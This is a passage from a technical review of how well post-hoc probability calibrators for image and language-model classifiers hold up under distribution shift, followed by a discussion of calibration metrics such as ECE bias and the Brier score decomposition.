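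Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted a network's predictions on ordinary photographs and on artistic renditions of the same classes, first by confidence and then by atypicality. Among predictions with confidence between 0.66 and 0.94, the most typical fifth was overconfident by 0.04 and the most atypical fifth by 0.35. A calibrator that uses only the confidence applies the same correction to both groups. When they fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures.

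A version of this has also been proved for logistic regression. The inputs follow a normal distribution and the labels come from a logistic model, so the result can't be due to distribution shift or a wrong model. Under some further conditions, including that the number of features is proportional to the number of training examples, the fitted classifier is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs further from the centre. The effect is stronger with fewer training examples.

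### Opposite errors at the same score

Inputs with the same score can also have errors in opposite directions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, study the difference between an input's own probability and its score $f(x)$,

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y - f(X) \mid X=x] = \eta(x) - f(x).$$

A negative value means the score is too high for that input. In one of their simulations, the inputs form three clusters, and the true logit differs from the classifier's logit by −1, 0 or +1, depending on the cluster. At a score of 0.5, the true rates are therefore 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. If the clusters are equally common, these rates average exactly 0.5, so a reliability diagram shows no error at that score and a calibrator has nothing to correct.

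To find such regions without knowing the clusters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network $\phi$ that turns each input into a point in a new space. They then average the residuals $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ of nearby labelled points:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training maximizes the squared local averages, which separates inputs with opposite errors. A penalty on small neighbourhoods keeps the network from isolating every point and fitting its noise. In the simulation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true $\delta$.

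They applied this method to all 48 combinations of 12 language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and this region contained on average 41% of the test examples. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling lowered the overall error, but their effect inside the regions was inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration on inputs that had been well calibrated. Adjusting each score according to $\hat\delta(x)$ reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions.

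These tests used held-out data from the same benchmarks. The formula is unreliable for a new kind of input, which has no labelled points nearby. The weights shrink rapidly with distance, so the nearest labelled point dominates the average, and the estimate is close to that point's residual, which depends on how one prediction happened to turn out. The denominator is close to zero for such inputs, so it can be used to flag them.

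### Why uncertainty scores miss these inputs

A system could treat unusual inputs separately if it could recognise them, but low confidence, the most obvious signal, was a weak one in the subtype study. A confidence cutoff that flagged 5% of seen-subtype images flagged only 12 to 16% of unseen-subtype images on the three ImageNet datasets and 6% on iNaturalist-25. A second score computed from the logits did no better.

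Ulmer and Cinà (2021) explain in *Know Your Limits* why uncertainty scores of ReLU classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues showed that the logits of such a network keep moving apart far from the training data. Its softmax probabilities therefore barely change there. Common uncertainty measures such as entropy depend only on these probabilities, so they settle at a constant value, and the network remains certain in areas where it has seen no data. Averaging several networks has the same problem, because each network's output settles like this.

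This explanation concerns inputs far from the training data, but an unseen subtype can be close to it. Su and colleagues also measured each image's distance from the nearest class centre in the network's internal features, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the features. An unseen-subtype image was further away than a seen-subtype image in 45 to 47% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so the unseen subtypes tended to be slightly closer. This is probably because the network had learned only broad labels and did not need to separate subtypes.

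A network with features pretrained on 1,000 finer classes did better. The share rose to 75% on ImageNet-25, and the difference between unseen and seen ECE before any calibration fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. So how useful a distance is depends heavily on what the network learned to distinguish.

### Choosing a temperature for each input

Density-aware calibration uses such distances to set a separate temperature for each input. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, compute an input's features at several layers of the network. At each layer $l$, they take the distance $s_l$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training examples, with $k$ between 10 and 200 in their experiments. The temperature is

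$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l, \qquad w_l \ge 0,$$

and the method divides all the logits by $S(x)$. The weights $w_l$ minimise the squared error of the resulting probabilities on an ordinary calibration set. Because they can't be negative, a greater distance never lowers the temperature.

Suppose two inputs to a binary classifier both have a logit of 3. With a temperature of 1, both get a probability of 0.95. If the second input lies far from the training data and gets a temperature of 3, its probability is 0.73. The rescaled logits can then go to isotonic regression or another calibrator, and the two inputs no longer fall in the same block.

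Tomani and colleagues tested the method on clean images and on images with five levels of damage. For DenseNet169, an image network trained on ImageNet, combining the method with a multi-class form of isotonic regression lowered average ECE from 7.4 to 4.5 points, and combining it with temperature scaling lowered it from 6.6 to 4.8. Most other combinations also improved, but the ECE of one calibrator based on a neural network rose from 11.0 to 15.0 on CIFAR-100. The method never gave the final logits a large weight, which suggests that earlier layers contain useful information that is unavailable to a calibrator using only the scores.

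The method misses unusual inputs that lie close to the training data at every layer it uses. The subtype study shows that this can happen in a network's features. However, it tested a different distance measure, and earlier layers may keep subtypes further apart. A higher temperature also cannot correct a wrong prediction, so in a binary problem the wrong class still gets a probability of at least 0.5.

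Atypicality-aware recalibration, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose, also adjusts the probabilities input by input:

$$\ln \hat P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \varphi(a(x))\,\ln \hat P(y\mid x) + S_y - \ln Z(x), \qquad \varphi(a) = c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 a^2.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\varphi$ acts as an inverse temperature. With equal class terms $S_y$, a probability of 0.9 in a binary problem stays at 0.9 if $\varphi = 1$ and falls to 0.71 if $\varphi = 0.4$. The class terms can raise the probabilities of rare classes and change the predicted class. The method has only three more parameters than classes and fits them by minimising log loss on the calibration set.

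In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the method improved calibration and accuracy for every skin-tone group without using the skin-tone labels. Its accuracy was 0.69 for the worst group, compared with 0.63 for the best group under temperature scaling, even with a separate temperature for each group.

To estimate atypicality in image networks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume that the last layer's features follow a normal distribution within each class, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. If $h$ is the input's feature vector and $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$, the atypicality becomes

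$$a(x) = \tfrac12 \min_y\,(h-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_y) + \text{constant}.$$

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, essentially the measure that ranked unseen subtypes as slightly more familiar than seen ones. On such a network, the method would give many inputs from unseen subtypes an ordinary correction. The quadratic function causes another problem for inputs much more atypical than any in the calibration set. If $c_2$ is positive, confidence eventually rises again with atypicality. If $c_2$ is negative, $\varphi$ eventually becomes negative too, which reverses the order of the classes apart from the effect of $S_y$.

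### Rejecting inputs without support

Other methods decline to give an answer when the training data offer too little support. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, proposes one for language models that classify text. (Schmaltz works at the company Reexpress AI and posted a first version in 2025.) A small extra network turns the model's internal features into a shorter vector and makes its own prediction. The method then combines three quantities:

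- similarity $q$, the number of nearest training examples, counted outwards from the input, that have the same predicted class and a correct prediction, up to the first example that fails either condition;
- distance $d$, the share of calibration examples that lie further from their nearest training example than the input does, calculated for each class, with the smallest share used;
- magnitude, the logits $z'_i$ of the extra network.

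They replace softmax with

$$\mathrm{SDM}_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d z'_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{d z'_c}}.$$

Since $(2+q)^{dz'} = e^{d\ln(2+q)\,z'}$, this is a softmax with temperature $1/(d\ln(2+q))$. For two classes whose logits differ by 3, with $q=20$, the higher probability is 0.999 when $d=0.8$ and 0.72 when $d=0.1$. If the input is further from the training data than every calibration example, $d$ is 0 and both classes get 0.5.

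Distance alone doesn't guarantee a low probability for an input with no matching neighbours. With $q=0$ and $d=0.8$, the higher probability is still 0.84. The full method, which Schmaltz calls the SDM estimator, therefore also rejects every input with $q=0$. It accepts the others only if their probability and a rescaled version of $q$ pass thresholds set on the calibration data.

Schmaltz tested the estimator with Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, using film reviews as training data and a target accuracy of 95%. The estimator accepted 68% of new reviews and was right on 99% of those. It accepted only 1% of short social media posts and was right on all of those. Temperature scaling with a similar extra network accepted 7% of the posts and was right on 87% of those. Temperature scaling applied directly to the language model accepted 79% of the posts and was right on 84%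 of those.

The estimator kept its accuracy by rejecting almost everything. It accepted about 50 of the 4,750 posts (1%) and was correct on all of them, but a sample that small gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy of only 0.94. On a set of factual statements, it accepted 12%, again without an error. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger language model, no thresholds met the target on the calibration data for this task, so the method rejected every statement. Rejection is useful where a person can take over the rejected cases, but it doesn't provide a calibrated probability for them.

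The estimator can also give unusual inputs high confidence if their features place them among familiar ones. Suppose the features of a new kind of big cat fall in the middle of a cluster of domestic cats that the network classified correctly. Then $q$ and $d$ are both large, and the formula increases confidence in the wrong answer. Schmaltz acknowledges that the method can't detect concept shift, because a change in the labels alone doesn't affect an input's features or neighbours.

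None of these methods would reliably catch the loan application from the new branch. Once the program has filled in a debt of 0, the record can have the same features, and therefore the same neighbours and distances, as that of an applicant with no debt. To tell the two apart, the lender has to record that the value was missing before the program replaces it. The lender could then withhold the calibrated probability for applicants whose debt was missing, or fit a separate calibrator for them once it knows how many have repaid.

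## How much calibration is lost in experiments with shifted data?

Most experiments on this question use images. Researchers fit a calibrator on ordinary images, then test it on corrupted images or images from another source. ECE usually rises with the severity of the shift, because accuracy falls faster than confidence.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. With every method, the quality of the predicted probabilities fell as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data but often failed under even a moderate shift. The study concentrated on networks designed to express uncertainty, so it left open how well other post-hoc calibrators would perform.

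### Damaged photographs

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, tested several post-hoc calibration methods on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and seven trained on ImageNet. They rotated, sheared, shifted or zoomed the CIFAR-10 test images, and applied 19 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet ones. Each kind of damage had ten levels, from none to a level at which accuracy was often close to chance.

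They tested two versions of isotonic regression. The ordinary version can change the predicted class, so it is presumably the traditional method with a separate map for each class. The other fits one shared map for all classes and never changes the predicted class. The table shows ECE averaged over all kinds of damage. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for a calibrator fitted on ordinary images and the second for one fitted on deliberately damaged images. The last two columns are averages over the individual networks.

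| Calibrator | ResNet50 on ImageNet | Seven ImageNet networks | Four CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.223 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.075 → 0.062 | 0.159 → 0.095 |
| Isotonic regression, separate maps | 0.142 → 0.037 | 0.139 → 0.049 | 0.175 → 0.077 |
| Isotonic regression, shared map | 0.072 → 0.041 | 0.071 → 0.059 | 0.161 → 0.087 |
| Histogram binning | not tested | not tested | 0.218 → 0.096 |

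With ordinary calibration images, isotonic regression with separate maps was worse than no calibration on six of the seven ImageNet networks. Temperature scaling was worse than no calibration on two of them. Histogram binning had the highest ECE of any calibrator on each of the four CIFAR-10 networks, and it was worse than no calibration on two of these.

### Steps or separate maps?

The poor isotonic results on ImageNet could come from the steps in the map or from fitting a separate map for each class. A single map shared by all classes helps to distinguish these explanations, because it is also fitted by isotonic regression. On ResNet50, separate maps had an ECE 0.093 higher than temperature scaling, and switching to a shared map removed 0.070 of this difference. Averaged over the seven networks, the shared map had a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.071 against 0.075).

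The comparison is imperfect because a shared map uses the scores of all 1,000 classes, so it has far more calibration points than a separate map and can have narrower blocks. It still shows that isotonic regression can do about as well as temperature scaling under these shifts when it has enough data.

The results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 1,000, so each separate map had many more positive examples. The average ECE of separate maps was only 0.014 higher than that of a shared map. But the two datasets also had different kinds of damage, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

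Using a separate map for each class can create overconfidence. Suppose that for a blurred photograph the map for "tractor" returns 0.3, and all the other maps return 0 because their lowest blocks contain no positives. If the program divides the outputs by their sum, "tractor" gets a probability of 1. This will happen more often with more classes, because each map has fewer positives.

ResNet50's log loss was also worst with separate maps. It was 7.97, compared with 2.81 without calibration, 2.65 with temperature scaling and 2.67 with a shared isotonic map. The Brier score was only slightly worse with separate maps than without calibration (0.692 against 0.667), which suggests that the log loss rose so much because separate maps often gave the true class a probability of almost 0.

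### Fitting the calibrator on damaged images

To get the second number in each cell of the table, Tomani and colleagues built a perturbed calibration set:

1. They measured the network's accuracy on the ordinary calibration images and chose ten target accuracies, evenly spaced from that value down to chance.
2. For each target, they searched for the amount of random pixel noise that lowered the accuracy to that level.
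3. They pooled the ten noisy versions of the calibration set, kept the original labels, and fitted the calibrator on the result.

The tests used kinds of damage that were absent from the calibration data. Even so, calibrating on the perturbed set lowered ECE in 51 of the 55 combinations of 11 networks and five calibrators in the main comparison. The largest exception was temperature scaling with VGG19 on ImageNet, where ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093.

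The method also lowered the ECE of every calibrator Tomani and colleagues tried with ResNet50 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. These photographs aren't artificially corrupted, so the benefit isn't limited to artificial shifts.

The averages in the table may still look better than the calibration at any one level of damage, because Tomani and colleagues pooled all ten levels before computing ECE. Underconfidence on clear images can then cancel overconfidence on damaged ones.

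Temperature scaling fitted on the perturbed set raised ECE on undamaged ImageNet images to about the level of an uncalibrated network. As with seen and unseen subtypes, no single temperature suited both undamaged and perturbed images, and the network became underconfident on the undamaged ones. Isotonic regression with separate maps stayed about as well calibrated on undamaged images as the standard calibrators. The authors attribute this to its flexibility, since it can lower most scores while leaving the highest ones, which come mostly from undamaged images, almost unchanged.

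The kind of damage applied to the calibration images also matters. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.176 when fitted on undamaged images. Fitting it on images with random pixel noise lowered the ECE to 0.049. Fitting it on images with four other kinds of damage, including blur and oversaturated colours, lowered it to 0.127, less than half as much of an improvement. With small calibration sets, isotonic regression fitted on damaged images could also substantially reduce accuracy.

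### Networks that start out underconfident

Most of the networks in these tests were overconfident before calibration, which had been the usual finding since Guo et al. (2017). Some later networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three image networks published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer.

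Temperature scaling corrected this underconfidence on familiar data, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. But shifts usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, so initial underconfidence gives a network a margin of safety that calibration removes.

Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each photograph in a group and classifies 90% of them correctly. A calibrator raises the confidence to 0.90. If fog then lowers the accuracy to 78%, the uncalibrated confidence is 0.02 too high and the calibrated confidence is 0.12 too high.

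Hekler and colleagues found this effect on photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Without calibration, ECE rose with severity for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. For EVA, every calibrator they tried raised ECE at the two highest levels. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

They also used two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer images collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images chosen because an older network misclassified them. Before calibration, the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original photographs, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Calibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but harmed it on the harder ImageNet-A, and it harmed EVA even on ImageNet-V2.

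Calibration can still be a good choice for newer networks despite these results. It clearly helped them on familiar and slightly damaged photographs, and even after calibration they had a lower ECE under severe shift than the older networks. The risk is assuming that some of a large improvement on familiar data will remain under any shift.

How well a network stays calibrated under shift also seems to depend on how it was trained rather than on its design. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on medical images and then tested them on images of skin conditions damaged in 15 ways. This time ECE rose with the damage for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the networks were robust on ImageNet mainly because they had already been trained on huge collections of similar photographs.

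### Natural shifts and unrelated images

Real shifts may look quite different from deliberately damaged photographs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts. These included breast X-rays from new scanners, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. The researchers combined five ways of training with ten post-hoc calibrators.

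The most effective change for single models was to add unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures. These images belonged to none of the $K$ classes, so the researchers gave every class a target of $1/K$, then fitted the calibrator as usual. They recommend adding about one unrelated image for every ten ordinary calibration images.

A small calculation shows how this works with temperature scaling. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives one class a logit of 3, and therefore a probability of 0.953, for every calibration image. If it is right on 95.3% of them, the best temperature is 1. Now add a tenth as many texture images, for which the classifier also gives a logit of 3. The average target for the predicted class becomes

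$$\frac{0.953 + 0.1\times 0.5}{1.1} = 0.911.$$

The best temperature rises to 1.29, which lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.953 to 0.911 on all images. If a shift reduces accuracy to 0.85, the calibration error is 0.06 instead of 0.10. But on familiar images, the classifier is underconfident by 0.04.

In this example the texture images contain no information about the coming shift and only make the calibrator more cautious. This fits the findings that texture images helped whether or not they resembled the images in the task, and that on several datasets they raised ECE on familiar data, sometimes substantially.

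It may also explain why adding texture images often worsened calibration, on both shifted and familiar data, for ensembles that average the predictions of three models. Averaging already lowers confidence when the models disagree, so lowering it further can easily make the ensemble underconfident. The best strategy for ensembles under shift was to calibrate each model with ordinary images and then average the results, although calibrating after averaging was usually better on familiar data. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members with every strategy.

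### Energy and distance

Unrelated images were originally part of a more complicated method, energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024. It calculates a temperature for each input from the energy of its logits:

$$F(z) = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1\bigl(F(z)\bigr) + \theta_2 P_2\bigl(F(z)\bigr).$$

Large logits give a low energy. $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature. $P_1$ is a normal density fitted to the energies of correctly classified calibration inputs, and $P_2$ is a normal density fitted to the energies of misclassified and unrelated inputs. The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared error on both kinds of image together. With positive weights, an input whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature and so a lower confidence.

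Energy-based calibration had performed very well on damaged photographs, but the calibrators it was compared with in those tests had not used any unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave all calibrators the same texture images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration. Among models trained from scratch, calibrators with texture images differed significantly from those without, but calibrators within each group did not differ significantly from one another. The test compared many combinations at once, so it could have missed small differences.

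The energy formula also gives the most extreme inputs no extra reduction in confidence. Both normal densities approach 0 for energies far from those in the calibration set, so the temperature goes back to $T_0$. And because the energy depends only on the logits, the method can't detect an unusual input with ordinary logits.

Density-aware calibration, which uses distances in the network's features, avoids this second limitation. It had improved most combinations when Tomani, Waseda and colleagues tested it on damaged photographs in 2023. Under natural shifts, it brought substantial gains on the breast X-rays but had little effect on several datasets and made some calibrators worse on the tissue slides.

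The choice of training method mattered less after post-hoc calibration. Without it, one of the five training methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. That method combined label smoothing, which softens the training labels, with entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain predictions. After calibration, none of the special methods consistently beat ordinary training. Starting from a large pretrained model helped under shift, whichever calibrator was used afterwards.

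### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling may do almost nothing when the shift is severe and the calibration set contains only clear images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features that each of 16 image encoders extracted from the images. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per dataset, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

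On clear images, the 16 classifiers had an average accuracy of 84%, and most were already well calibrated, with average ECEs below 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. ECE rose to 0.400 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.241 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. After temperature scaling, these values were slightly higher, at 0.403 and 0.251.

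As on ImageNet-25 in the subtype study, most of the classifiers needed little correction on familiar images, so temperature scaling changed little.

Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE of the encoders under this level of cloud, about 0.09, but temperature scaling raised it by 0.07. Swin-Tiny may have lost a margin of safety, as EVA did in the tests by Hekler and colleagues.

The table compares the effect of temperature scaling in the three studies. Negative numbers are improvements.

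| Study | Classifiers and test images | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tomani and colleagues | Seven ImageNet networks, average over all damage | −0.038 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, familiar photographs | −0.078 |
| Hekler and colleagues | EVA, damage at level 4 | +0.018 |
| Hekler and colleagues | EVA, damage at level 5 | +0.034 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Satellite-pretrained encoders, cloud at level 3 | +0.003 |
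| Lehmann and colleagues | Photograph-pretrained encoders, cloud at level 3 | +0.010 |

In all three studies, the effect of temperature scaling under shift depends on the correction it learned on familiar data. The correction helps if the classifier was already overconfident on that data, but adjusts confidence in the wrong direction if the classifier was underconfident.

Calibration on clear images was also little help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clear images and again under the middle level of cloud. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. As the damage increased, dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence hardly improved accuracy.

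The two alternatives to temperature scaling also had drawbacks. Ensembles of five linear classifiers reduced ECE somewhat at the middle level of cloud, but increased it for some encoders under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clear images.

The study covers only artificial damage, and the heaviest was extreme: full cloud cut average accuracy to 15%. Motion blur was milder. At its middle level, accuracy was still 66%, and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 0.2.

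### Language-model classifiers

There is much less evidence for text. In Schmaltz's test, temperature scaling missed its accuracy target when the texts changed from film reviews to social media posts, but the test covered only one model and one change of text source.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, show how calibration error can change even without a shift. They trained the language model Llama3-8B to answer multiple-choice science questions and measured its ECE on held-out questions throughout. ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They found the same pattern in two image networks. Their remedy keeps the final model's predictions close to those of the early model during training, so it isn't a post-hoc calibrator.

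A post-hoc calibrator fitted to one version of a model may not suit a version with more training, because the meaning of a score can change even when the inputs and labels stay the same. Teams therefore need to refit the calibrator after each round of training.

### Do flexible calibrators fail more than simple ones?

Flexible calibrators fail more when they have too little data for each part of the calibration map, but the experiments don't show that they fail more in general. The strongest evidence against them comes from separate isotonic maps on ImageNet and histogram binning on CIFAR-10. In the study of unseen subtypes, vector scaling also transferred worse than a single temperature on three of four datasets.

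Hekler and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage for flexible maps. On familiar ImageNet photographs, a shared isotonic map and a spline were better calibrated than temperature scaling for all six networks. Their advantage shrank as the images were damaged more, and at the highest level of damage temperature scaling was better for the Vision Transformer. On four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant of it were the most reliable even without a shift. One of these sets contained only 780 images in total, so there was little data for fitting a flexible map.

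In the experiments by Tomani and colleagues, however, the shared isotonic map had about the same average ECE as temperature scaling. A slightly more flexible form of temperature scaling, which mixes the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes, did better than the plain form on 8 of the 11 networks. Under the natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, a shared isotonic map and temperature scaling did not differ significantly when both used the same kind of calibration data. Isotonic regression with separate maps, combined with temperature scaling, did tend to lower accuracy.

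Flexibility can even be an advantage when the calibration set contains difficult inputs. Separate isotonic maps had the worst average ECE on the ImageNet networks, but fitting them on perturbed images instead lowered it by 0.090 to 0.049, better than the 0.062 for temperature scaling. They also stayed well calibrated on undamaged images. By comparison, temperature scaling and a shared isotonic map differed by only 0.004 when both were fitted on ordinary images.

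The evidence on histogram binning is much weaker than the evidence on isotonic regression. It comes from four networks tested on artificially corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. None of the studies of natural shifts or newer networks tested histogram binning. Its poor result on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for binary problems with large bins, where its guarantees on unshifted data are strongest.

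## Which measurements on labelled data reveal a failed calibrator?

The most direct check on a stepped calibrator is a table with one row per output value, comparing the predicted probability with the observed rate. The labels must come from the new data, because isotonic regression always looks perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) shows that its decisions on the fitting data are also never worse than decisions based on the original scores, whatever the threshold.

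Suppose a calibrator has four levels and a team labels 1,000 randomly chosen new inputs. The signed error is the output minus the observed rate of positives, so a positive error means the output is too high.

| Output | Labels | Positives | Observed rate | 95% interval for the rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 48 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 | −0.02 |
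| 0.60 | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.89 | +0.10 |

If the system acts on outputs of at least 0.85, it acts on the 70 inputs in the last row. A confidence of 0.90 implies seven mistakes among them, but the system makes 14. The interval for that row excludes 0.90, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What a single ECE hides

The ECE of this table is only 0.018. The 700 inputs with output 0.02 have no effect on the system's decisions, but they get most of the weight in the average. With these counts, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.013 even if all four outputs were exactly right, so a value of 0.018 would not raise concern.

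This upward bias arises because ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. The bias grows with the number of bins. For 1,000 inputs with perfectly calibrated outputs, all close to 0.9, the expected ECE is about 0.024 with ten equal-mass bins and about 0.07 with 100. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that even the better estimators need at least 500 samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

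Wide bins have less of this bias, but errors of opposite sign can cancel inside them. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 1 contains equal numbers of inputs with outputs 0.85 and 0.95, whose true rates are 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. The average output and the average true rate are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every output in it is wrong by 0.10.

The signs of the errors can help explain a failure. Pure label shift towards fewer positives always makes all the signed errors positive, as in the hospital example, where the prevalence fell. If a classifier has instead become too extreme in both directions, its signed errors are positive at high outputs and negative at low ones.

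### Debiased and smoothed versions

For squared differences, the bias has a simple correction. If all $n_j$ labelled inputs in block $j$ have output $a_j$ and the observed rate is $\bar y_j$, then

$$(a_j-\bar y_j)^2 - \frac{\bar y_j(1-\bar y_j)}{n_j-1}$$

is on average equal to the true squared error, because the second term estimates how much chance adds. In the table, weighting the blocks by size and taking the square root gives 0.039 without the correction and 0.030 with it. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval from an estimator of this kind.

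The bias correction is only approximate for absolute differences, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) calls its own version heuristic. The paper also warns that the bias can differ in size between models, so ignoring it can make comparisons misleading even on the same test set.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared several estimators of calibration error on simulated labels drawn from realistic calibration curves. Equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. The least biased method was a sweep, which uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while the observed rates still rise from bin to bin. The sweep assumes that the true rate rises with the score, and a shift that reverses the order of two blocks would break that assumption.

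Smoothed ECE has no bins. The version in *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) adds random noise to the logits before comparing outputs with rates, which spreads each label over nearby outputs. The user must choose the amount of noise instead of the number of bins. This version can't handle isotonic outputs of exactly 0 or 1, because their logits are infinite. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that another smoothed measure made it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression, because that measure's plots don't show how far the outputs spread from the overall rate.

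### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can stay the same even when a calibrator fails. Suppose the hospital's calibrator has two outputs, 0.20 and 0.80, which are equally common and match the true rates exactly at 50% prevalence. Its Brier score is 0.16. On the ward with 10% prevalence, the true rates for these outputs are 0.03 and 0.31, but the Brier score is still 0.16. This is because the score here depends only on how often the output is on the correct side of 0.5, which is 80% of patients in both places.

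Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose a split that reveals the failure. They fit isotonic regression to the new labels and compare three Brier scores: $S$ for the original outputs, $S_C$ for the refitted ones, and $S_R$ for a constant output equal to the overall rate of positives. Then

$$S = \underbrace{(S-S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_R-S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

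| | Study sample (50%) | Ward (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.085 |
| Discrimination | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.090 |

On the ward, always predicting 0.10 would score 0.09, much better than the calibrator. Discrimination has also fallen, although the classifier separates sick from healthy patients as well as before. Discrimination can never exceed the uncertainty, which is small when few patients are sick, so it is a poor measure for comparing populations with different prevalences.

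The 2020 paper applies the split to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. The European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. Their discrimination was the second best of four methods, at 0.044, but their miscalibration was 0.066, which a calibrator could reduce. Because the estimated miscalibration can never be negative, part of that 0.066 comes from the isotonic refit fitting noise in so few forecasts.

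The verdict can also depend on whether the labels record only the majority judgment or the full distribution of judgments. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used sentence pairs that had each been judged by 100 people. For one small language model, Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full distribution. The temperature fitted to majority labels had the lower ECE against those labels on one dataset (0.091 versus 0.130), but the one fitted to the full distribution had the better Brier score against that distribution (0.140 versus 0.184).

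### Tied outputs

Equal-mass bins cause a problem for stepped calibrators, which can give many inputs the same output. The boundary between two bins can fall within a group of tied inputs, and the bin each input goes into then depends on how the program orders ties.

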